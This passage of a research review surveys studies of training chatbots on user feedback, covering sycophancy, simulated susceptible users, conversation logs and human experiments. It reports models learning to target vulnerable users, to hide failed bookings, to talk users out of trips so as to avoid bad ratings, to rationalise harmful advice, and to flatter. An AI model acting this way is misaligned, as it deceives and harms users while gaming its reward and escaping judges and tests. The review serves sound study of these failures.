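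In therapy talk and politics, filtering with a judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned the behaviour from the ones that passed. Among those, slightly more encouraging responses got slightly better ratings, and the model extrapolated from that difference, consistent with the covariance result of Shapira and colleagues. By the end of training in therapy talk, the judge was rejecting nearly all of the model's conversations. The same judge would be more useful for checking responses before they reach the user, at least where the harm is this obvious.

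In booking and action advice, the judge missed much of the harm, even though the researchers had let it see the failed booking and told it that hiding errors from the user counted as deception. Filtering stopped the model from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking, for example by bringing up the weather in New York. A user would soon discover a missing ticket, but might never realise that the chatbot had talked them out of a trip to avoid a bad rating.

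### Why standard tests missed the change

The researchers also ran two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different answer. The other checks whether the model praises a poem or argument more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences.

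Scores often barely changed, even for models trained only on susceptible users. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before training. Training on action advice even lowered measured sycophancy. In therapy talk, adding safety data improved the scores but did not fix the behaviour, so a developer relying on the scores would have been falsely reassured.

The tests missed the change because their prompts contained neither the situations nor the user notes that triggered it. The behaviour did extend beyond the training examples. A model trained on action advice, for instance, also lied consistently about bookings. In the discussion of their online summary, the researchers expected that adding the notes on susceptible users to the test prompts would reveal much more sycophancy. They thought developers could feasibly run such tests regularly on every user's stored memory,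 though the tests would probably catch only some of the harm.

Reading a model's reasoning is also an unreliable check. The researchers took a model trained with users of whom 10% were susceptible and asked it to reason privately before it responded. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, and the model concluded that the doctors were wrong. Because these examples were selected and the instructions pressed the model hard to explain its motives, the examples don't show how common such reasoning is.

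### Objections to simulated feedback

Prompted models produced all the ratings, so the prompts largely determined what the training rewarded. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated users don't represent users in general. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough, and that some real people do prefer validation, judge only short-term results or can't see what a chatbot has done.

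The reply is convincing about the share of users but less convincing about the feedback signal, because the simulated users rated every conversation, whereas real users seldom react. If 2% of users are susceptible and people react to 0.1% of responses, collecting ten positive reactions from susceptible users takes at least 500,000 responses. A large product could easily supply that many, but real reactions would also be less consistent.

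Some settings also rewarded harm unusually well, with a booking tool that always failed or harmful choices that always turned out well. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic. They aimed to show that the behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, and the experiment does show that, but it can't show how often it would happen in practice. The choice of reward is realistic enough, however. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) deliberately trained models to increase simulated users' engagement, which was measured in one task by how much money the user agreed to donate.

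Williams and colleagues used no real users, citing cost and ethics. They point to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which people had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Standard training on human preferences made the model more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about a text and by 18.3% for programming. Williams and colleagues argue that users should be easier to game than paid raters, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater. That is plausible, but the 2024 study tested judgements of correctness and didn't look at whether the model targeted particular people.

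### Newer models and real audiences

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found related effects in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts under instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message. Training reinforced the version most of them preferred, and one variant also taught the model to predict what the audience thought of each version.

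In nine of ten comparisons, problems such as false product claims, disinformation and encouragement of harmful acts became more common after training. Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The exception was Llama on the same task, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% as the posts became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches contained more false claims after training, but sales barely rose.

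El and Zou also tested one result on real people. Participants saw product descriptions from Llama before and after training, and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. Simulated buyers had preferred it 55.9% of the time, so the simulation closely predicted people's preferences on this task. The test didn't establish whether the false claims caused that preference.

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) based simulated feedback on Democrats' and Republicans' answers to Pew surveys. In an exploratory test, they trained each model on an equal mix of both groups' preferences and told it which party the user belonged to. Afterwards, naming a different party changed Mistral-7B's answers to 19–24% of new questions, moving them towards that party's views. It changed only 3–4% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's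 answers, and the effect on GPT-OSS-20B varied with the wording of the prompt. The test, which trained each model only once, shows that models can learn to tailor their answers to a user's party but don't always do so.

### Model size and safety training

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, the closest follow-up to the original experiment, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested whether better models resist learning harmful behavior. They trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on therapy talk, action advice and politics. Half the users in each setting were susceptible. In therapy talk the model again saw notes on the user's character, but in the other two settings it had to infer susceptibility from how the message was written. They measured how much more harmful each model's responses were for susceptible users than for the others, at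 the worst point in training.

In therapy talk, larger models singled out susceptible users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and targeted harm. Larger models did more targeted harm in action advice (+0.81) and politics (+0.72). To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action advice step by step to resemble therapy talk. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The correlation approached that of therapy talk only when they also described the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed the clues in the writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting an approval-seeking tone.

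Size alone didn't protect models in therapy talk. Two models with 7 billion parameters but no instruction or safety training behaved about as harmfully there as the smallest chat models. The update rule may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five responses to the same prompt, so training could reinforce only what a model already produced fairly often. The earlier experiment picked the best ten of 160 conversations, which makes it easier for a rare harmful response to become common. This might help explain why even the largest Gemma-2 model became harmful in that experiment, though the two studies differ in other ways.

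Existing safety tests were again poor predictors of harm. Of seven benchmarks, only the one for sycophancy strongly predicted harm in action advice, and it didn't do so in therapy talk. The models' responses before training were no better as predictors, since three of the five Qwen models showed no difference between the groups before training and a large one afterward.

Three human raters scored 150 responses and agreed with the model that measured harm almost as well as they agreed with each other. This supports the harm measurements but not the simulated reactions, and a second language model agreed poorly with the one that played the users. The 11 chat models were also no newer than those in the original experiment, so it is still unknown whether the pattern holds for today's largest models.

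### Pooling feedback and delaying it

Pooling reactions from different groups can keep models from diverging. Törnberg and colleagues trained one copy of a model on feedback that was 90% Democratic and another on feedback that was 90% Republican. The copies then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties differ, depending on the model. In a test with a smaller model, the share of differing answers fell from 31.9% with separate feedback to 3.8% when both copies learned from the whole population.

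Training a single model on everyone's reactions doesn't prevent it from targeting particular users. Williams and colleagues trained their model this way, and the notes still allowed it to treat users differently. Mistral-7B also learned to tailor its answers when trained on a balanced mix.

Asking for the user's reaction later addresses the problem in the reward itself. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that knew the features of three products, which the user had to ask about. When the simulated user rated the assistant straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction but lowered the real value of the purchase. The assistant learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. In the other version, the user gave the rating only after a language model had simulated what followed the purchase. Exaggerating then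 no longer improved the rating, because the simulated outcome depended on the product rather than on the assistant's description of it.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people. They set the value of each person's decision at −1 if the product failed a stated requirement, 0 if the person bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

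| Measure | Rated straight after the conversation | Rated after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants were almost equally satisfied with the two assistants at first, so an immediate thumbs up would hardly have distinguished them. The researchers gave participants their requirements, and a single fact determined whether a product met those requirements. The outcome is much harder to simulate when someone asks whether to leave a job or how to deal with an addiction, because the rating is then only as accurate as the model's prediction of that person's future.

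## Studies of recorded conversations: how much a reaction reveals

Real users, unlike simulated ones, seldom rate a response, but they often write another message. Several research groups have studied whether a model can learn from those messages, using WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. The users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their logs.

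### What people write next

For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a study at Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the WildChat users' messages. First requests made up 27.1% of messages and new requests 40.4%. In another 26.5%, users retried a request with feedback, such as a correction or an added detail, and in 4.8% they repeated it without any. Only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback, which suggests that people mostly continue a conversation when they still want something changed.

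The Meta researchers define "feedback" broadly. In one example, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes there see it. The researchers count the second question as a retry with feedback, so their training treats the first answer as unsatisfactory. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on the same collection but treated engaged follow-up questions as mild approval. The two methods could therefore train a model in opposite directions on the same message. Peng and colleagues classed 17% of follow-ups as negative, while retries with feedback make up 36% of follow-ups in the Meta analysis once first requests are excluded.

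People can identify feedback fairly consistently, but an inexpensive model did it poorly. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 108 conversations by hand. Agreement between two of them on whether a message contained feedback had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini, with an improved prompt, found only 36% of the feedback they had marked, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback.

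Judging whether the user was satisfied is harder. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog commentary on OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, reports that human annotators agreed only slightly on the quality of interactions (a kappa of 0.13). In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), the sentiment of developers' follow-up prompts correlated moderately with their thumbs up or down (about 0.5), but only 32 turns had both. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined 5,000 rated conversations with assistants that guide people through practical tasks, and found no single feature of users' behaviour that correlated strongly with their ratings. For example, wordier users gave slightly lower ratings (a correlation of −0.14).

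Clear feedback can still be wrong. Users often object when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues had another model find and correct 572 labels based on these objections, out of about 186,000 labels. When they left the 572 uncorrected, the reward model's accuracy at preferring a justified refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 39.7% when they also removed a second cleaning step, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but about three wrong labels in a thousand were enough to reverse the model's preference. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with praise. The prompts behind praised responses were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for complying with inappropriate requests.

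With these corrections, the reactions were informative. The larger of Peng and colleagues' two reward models scored 69.7% on a test of choosing the correct answer when style favours the wrong one. The best of the conventional reward models they tested, which were trained on human comparisons, scored 62.8%. On a more general test, Peng and colleagues' larger model scored 86.0%, below most of the others. With the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

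### Rewriting answers and ranking them

The Meta researchers call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. Its two versions both use a persona, a summary of up to five points about how a user likes the assistant to respond. A language model writes the persona from that user's earlier messages.

One version rewrites poor answers. When a user retries with feedback, the model being trained revises its earlier answer in light of the new message. If the user asked for more statistics, for instance, the rewrite adds some. An existing reward model, which also sees the persona, discards rewrites that it scores below the original. The remaining pairs serve as training data for Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a policy directly on comparisons by maximising

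log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

Here y⁺ is the rewrite, y⁻ is the original answer, and the other symbols mean the same as in KTO. Training raises the probability of the rewrite relative to the original. The prompt contains the conversation and the persona but not the follow-up, so the model learns to give the better answer without first seeing a complaint.

The other version doesn't need a reaction to the answer, so it can learn from requests that users never followed up. The model writes 64 answers to a request, the reward model scores them using the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the training pair. However, the scores only estimate what someone with that persona would like.

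The researchers tested models that all started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had OpenAI's o3 play 100 WildChat users, based on the users' histories, and choose between a model's new answer and ChatGPT's original one.

| Training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites made with the feedback | 52.0% |
| Ranking without personas | 47.9% |
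| Ranking with personas | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on what users had said. Rewriting from scratch gained 13.8 points, and using the feedback added another 5.7. Personas added 3.4 points to ranking. Feedback and personas made little difference on two general benchmarks, which have no user history.

Without the reward model's filter, training on rewrites gained only 2.5 points in this test, instead of more than 20. This suggests that raw feedback is too noisy to use without filtering. It also means that the reward model's preferences shaped what the system learned from users.

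Ten people also compared the two trained models' answers with the untrained model's, and preferred the trained models' answers 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They weren't the original users, and they didn't compare training with feedback to training without it. Another weakness of the data is that the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's, so users' follow-ups were reactions to answers that were no longer in the training data.

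In a separate experiment, feedback on mathematics raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The feedback came from simulated users, who used existing human annotations to point out the first wrong step in a solution. Real students can't always locate a mistake so reliably.

### Comparing probabilities before and after the reaction

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with rewrites and reward models. Their method, self-distillation, uses the model as its own teacher, much as Shen and colleagues did with their tutors. The model answers, the user replies, and the same model then reads its original answer again with the user's reply added to the prompt. For each token (a word or part of a word), the method calculates

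Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)],

where x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message and yᵢ is the i-th token of the answer. If knowing the reply makes a token more likely, A is positive and training reinforces that token. If it makes the token less likely, training discourages it.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.60 before seeing the complaint and 0.06 after. The comma's A is then log(0.06/0.60) = −2.3, so training makes the model less likely to continue after "YES". If the probability of "YES" itself hasn't changed, its A is zero and training doesn't push it up or down. A thumbs down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

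Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the log-ratio for a whole answer on average equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term. These assumptions fit the example badly because they treat the model as a Bayesian reasoner inferring which answer came before the user's message. A complaint about extra words is good evidence that the answer had extra words, so such a reasoner would give the wordy answer a higher probability. The actual method can do the opposite because the model is prompted to use the message as guidance, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

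The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 conversations from a subset of WildChat that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. They also trained one of the models on a random sample of the same size. The table shows results for two of the models on general requests (AlpacaEval 2.0), precise instructions (IFEval), and hard mathematics and coding questions (ArenaHard).

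| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, none | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 |

Most of the gains are small, and results on hard questions sometimes got worse. But the method worked better on unselected conversations than one might expect. When a user changed the subject, for example by asking for 27 × 4 after receiving a draft email, A stayed close to zero in the examples the researchers examined.

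GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these logs, so the data is off-policy. Correcting for this would require the probabilities those models gave each token, which the logs don't contain, so the update is biased.

All the evidence that self-distillation can personalise a model comes from simulated users. One language model played a user who wanted concise, casual answers suitable for a beginner, and the same model judged the results. The trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the trained model soon adapted. The simulated users commented after every answer and talked only about the preferences in their profile. A model would learn much more slowly from a person who mentions length once a week, among questions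 about other things.

The method also relies on the model's interpretation of the user's message. If a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is mistaken and the model tends to back down, training will teach it to give the wrong answer sooner. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish benign feedback from attempts to steer the model towards harm.

### Whether the feedback helps

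Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. They collected answers that had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each, one using the original answer and the complaint, and the other from the user's request alone. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on one set or the other. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written for testing, and WildBench, which has longer, more complex requests from real users. When the conversations came from WildChat, the scores were as follows.

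| Replacement answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on MT-Bench, the easier benchmark, and hurt on WildBench, the harder one. With conversations from a second collection, it helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unstated wishes might follow such requests less closely.

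Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the view that user feedback is too noisy to be very useful. Without any training, they had a model revise each flawed answer twice, once with the user's feedback and once without, and a stronger model judged whether each revision had addressed the user's complaint. On 1,000 real cases, feedback raised the share of fixed issues from 70% to 89% for a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for a small one, Qwen3-8B.

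A judge that compared the two revisions directly, without being given the complaint, usually preferred the one written without feedback. In the 215 cases where only the large model's revision with feedback had fixed the issue, the judge still chose the unfixed answer 63% of the time and the fixed one 34%. For the small model, it chose the fixed answer in 54% of such cases. If automatic judges often miss the improvement, studies that rely on them will underestimate the value of feedback. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a reward model. On WildChat, answers written using the complaint beat those written from scratch 44% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, and only 9% when it wasn't.

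The real data can't show how often the judge was wrong, because nobody knows for certain which answers were fixed. Human annotators checked a sample of the model's verdicts on whether a revision had dealt with the complaint, and they agreed with the model only weakly (kappa = 0.24). A revision can also make an answer worse by doing what the user asked. If the user's correction was mistaken, a revision that accepted it would count as a fix, but a judge that preferred the original answer would be right.

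Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore ran the same test on answers they had damaged on purpose, for example by reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential step. The feedback was known to be correct, and humans agreed with the verdicts much more closely (kappa 0.81). Feedback raised the rate of fixes from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 49% to 81% for the small one. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the answer, the judge still failed to prefer it in 45% of the large model's cases and 19% of the small model's. This is stronger evidence that judges overlook real corrections, though the feedback was simulated.

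The damaged answers also allowed a comparison of kinds of feedback. Explaining how to fix the problem raised the rate of fixes by about 9 points for the large model and 32 for the small one. Saying only that the answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs down conveys, raised it by about 3 points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. A complaint can help a model fix its current answer without teaching it how to answer other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their result to carry over to training, but they didn't test this. The faulty judges might explain some of the poor WildBench scores, since a model graded those too. But they don't easily explain why the same training improved scores on MT-Bench, which the same judge graded.

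### Feedback for everyone and feedback for one person

Another likely reason for the mixed results is that much feedback concerns only the person who gave it. Before their test on real data, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide whether each piece of feedback would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. The model decided that only 47.9% would, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan, which is a poor reason to change the recipe for everyone else.

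Liu and colleagues kept such cases and trained their models to give the revised answer in response to the original request, so a complaint like this one would have taught a model to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. If the 47.9% figure holds more widely, a shared model trained on all complaints would apply one user's wishes to everyone about half the time.

How much feedback gives reliable guidance depends on how one counts it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into separate points, using data that Peng and colleagues had already filtered. About 19% of the points were things any good answer to the request needed, 43% were optional refinements, and 38% gave no reliable guidance. They trained a shared component, which changes the model's default answers, on the necessary corrections, and a second component to learn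 when an optional refinement is worth making. Training the shared component on both kinds of feedback lowered scores by about two points on each of two general benchmarks, as did discarding the refinements.

Li, Pan and colleagues also compared their method with self-distillation from whole messages, using simulated feedback. Self-distillation barely changed the average score of Qwen3-8B (from 49.2 to 49.6) and slightly lowered that of a larger model, Ministral3-14B (from 49.8 to 48.7). Their method reached 55.9 and 53.2. The result fits the idea that different parts of a message call for different updates, although the researchers were testing a rival to their own method. They also found that 97% of simulated tasks came with fully usable feedback, compared with 50% of real ones, so results from simulated users probably overstate how fast a system would learn from real people.

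Their refinement component receives the request and the draft answer, but no information about who is asking. It can learn that a certain kind of request often benefits from an example, but not that a particular user is vegan. Personal learning has to capture such individual differences, and preferences vary enough for this to matter. When the Meta researchers had a model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, 50% seemed to want full, informative answers and 36% concise ones. A shared model that learned the most common preference would regularly annoy users who don't share it.

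But personal feedback accumulates slowly. If a quarter of someone's messages contain feedback and half of that is personal, 100 messages contain about 13 personal comments, spread over many topics. The Meta researchers train one shared model with each user's persona in the prompt, which combines feedback from all users while still allowing different answers for each. But the persona also gives the model the kind of information that Williams and colleagues' model used to single out susceptible users.

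### What the logs leave out

Conversation logs show how users reacted at the time, but rarely show whether the conversation later helped or harmed them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied conversations with Claude that could undermine people's ability to judge or act for themselves. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential to do this a thumbs up at a higher rate than the baseline. The ratings were voluntary, and because they covered whole conversations, they don't show which response users liked.

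Silence is just as hard to interpret, because satisfied users often leave without commenting, and so do users who have given up. Even in the subset of WildChat selected for signs of feedback, about 6,000 of 20,000 conversations ended after a single answer. Users who do react aren't typical. In the logs of the task assistants, ratings clustered at 1 and 5 out of 5, which suggests that people with middling experiences mostly didn't leave ratings. The Meta researchers kept only users with at least three conversations and meaningful feedback, so a system trained this way learns mainly from people who return and explain what they want.

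Logs also record a reaction only to the answer the user received. The original users never saw the revised answers in any of these studies, so the studies used a language model, a reward model or strangers to predict which answer those users would have preferred. A log allows a fair comparison of strategies if the assistant sometimes chose between them at random and recorded the probabilities, as NJFun did when it varied its questions to callers. Ordinary chat logs don't record these probabilities. If a tutor gives hints mainly to strong students and full solutions to struggling ones, hints will look better in its logs even if both work equally well.

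## Do people reward flattery? Preference data and experiments with people

Training on approval produces flattery only if people's reactions favour it. Williams and colleagues built that preference into their simulated users. Researchers have tested whether real people share it by analysing records of which answers people preferred and by running experiments in which people talk to more or less agreeable chatbots.

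### What people choose between two answers

The best-known early evidence is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on agreeable chatbots, summarises its results. People chose answers that matched the user's opinion more often than answers that didn't, and reward models trained on people's choices tended to score matching answers higher. Both people and reward models also ranked a persuasive flattering answer above a correct one often enough to matter.

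This suggested that people like agreement and that models learn to provide it, but people may like agreement because it is often accurate rather than because it is flattering. If 80% of users' claims are true, someone who cares only about accuracy will prefer the answer that agrees with the user 80% of the time.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore took into account whether the user was right. A language model first labelled the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. An answer counted as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. The model matched the researchers' majority label on 92% of 299 examples, and experts' labels on 93% of another 99.

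The researchers graded 41,783 instances from three collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers acted as users. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website compared answers, usually from two different models. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs.

| Preferred answer was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
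|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap between more and less (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |

When two answers differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. This preference is modest, and its size also depends on what the user had claimed.

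| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these figures weaken the simple story that people reward flattery, since people often favoured agreement where it was appropriate. The HH-RLHF data fit this conclusion, because the gap nearly disappears for invalid moral claims. The Chatbot Arena data fit it much less well, because the gap there is larger for invalid moral claims than for valid claims of either kind.

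Chatbot Arena is also the closest of the three to a live product, because its users judge answers to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that the bias towards agreement would be strongest in that situation. The figures are consistent with this, but the collections also differ in their topics, models and instructions to annotators.

Some of the 23.4-point gap may come from people who wanted a softer correction rather than an endorsement of bad behaviour, because a gentle challenge scores as more agreeable than a harsh one. Across all claims in Chatbot Arena, preferred answers were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to count as inappropriate agreement. The Community Alignment figure is also uncertain, because a category needed only a little over 100 comparisons to qualify. With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval would run from at least −13 to +8, so the figure could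 be negative by chance.

The preference was stronger among users who signalled that they weren't open to disagreement. Higher stakes had no consistent effect. The gap was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8), but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5).

Even when people prefer agreement because it is warranted, a model trained on their preferences might learn that agreement in general earns reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest balancing the data to include enough cases where correction is right. Strong optimisation can amplify a small preference, and they didn't train a model on any of the three collections, so the study doesn't show how much flattery each would produce.

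A model can also learn to flatter when a language model, rather than users, grades its answers. In one study, researchers searched for 20 appealing values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make a grader favour sycophancy. Another model then wrote the grading criteria. The criteria for social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that avoided correcting users even when they had the facts wrong. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases after training on criteria that emphasised these values, and in 36.9% after training on criteria that favoured their opposites. The rate was higher for all 20 values than for their opposites. The effect is small considering that the researchers had selected values likely to produce it, and 20 values picked at random gave differences in both directions.

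### Liking, returning and learning

Preference data records which answer people chose but not how it affected them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict adapted from a Reddit post whose author the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an affirming or disapproving chatbot over eight turns.

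The table shows the estimated effect of affirmation compared with disapproval, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varied source (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
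| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People preferred the affirming replies, which made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its influence.

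Because Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval, part of the difference they found may come from the effect of criticism. They had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared affirming and neutral chatbots in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the affirming chatbot hadn't made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The study measured different outcomes from those of Cheng and colleagues, but its results suggest that an affirming chatbot may do little more harm than a neutral one in a single conversation.

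It is also unclear whether the change in the experiment on real conflicts was harmful, because nobody established who had been in the right, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because uninvolved Reddit users had judged those cases, though their judgments can be wrong.

Hall and Hart (2026) compared agreeing, challenging and default chatbots in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. According to Lee, 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with one of the three. People liked the agreeing chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed replies. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeing one. Lee does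 not report the size of these differences.

This experiment separates people's enjoyment from their sense of having learned, but neither measures benefit. Users of the standard chatbot tested by Eleftheriou and colleagues felt they understood a concept well, but they explained it poorly. Longer replies are ambiguous too, because people may write more when they have to defend themselves. Hall and Hart didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision about their relationship.

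Measuring benefit is easier when there is a correct answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers. The rule was that every number was even. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, compared with 5.9% of those who used an unmodified GPT chatbot. That chatbot behaved indistinguishably from one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Someone who suspects a narrower rule, such as even numbers rising by two, can see many examples that fit both rules without learning that the real one is broader. Checking the chatbot's statements for errors wouldn't reveal this problem.

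PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025). Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the reverse. In the third experiment, one-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on attitudes, and validation for most of the effect on enjoyment. A chatbot could therefore validate people's feelings and still give them both sides of the evidence, though a single thumbs-up for the whole response wouldn't teach it to do so.

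People can recognise flattery when researchers ask about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. But participants in experiments by Rathje and colleagues tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, and those in experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the affirming model objective, fair or honest.

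### What happens over several weeks

People might enjoy flattery at first but tire of it later, or they might get lasting support from it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by following 1,364 people for three weeks, randomly assigning them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed topics such as relationships, careers and habits with it every other day. The sycophantic chatbot actively supported the user's views, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side.

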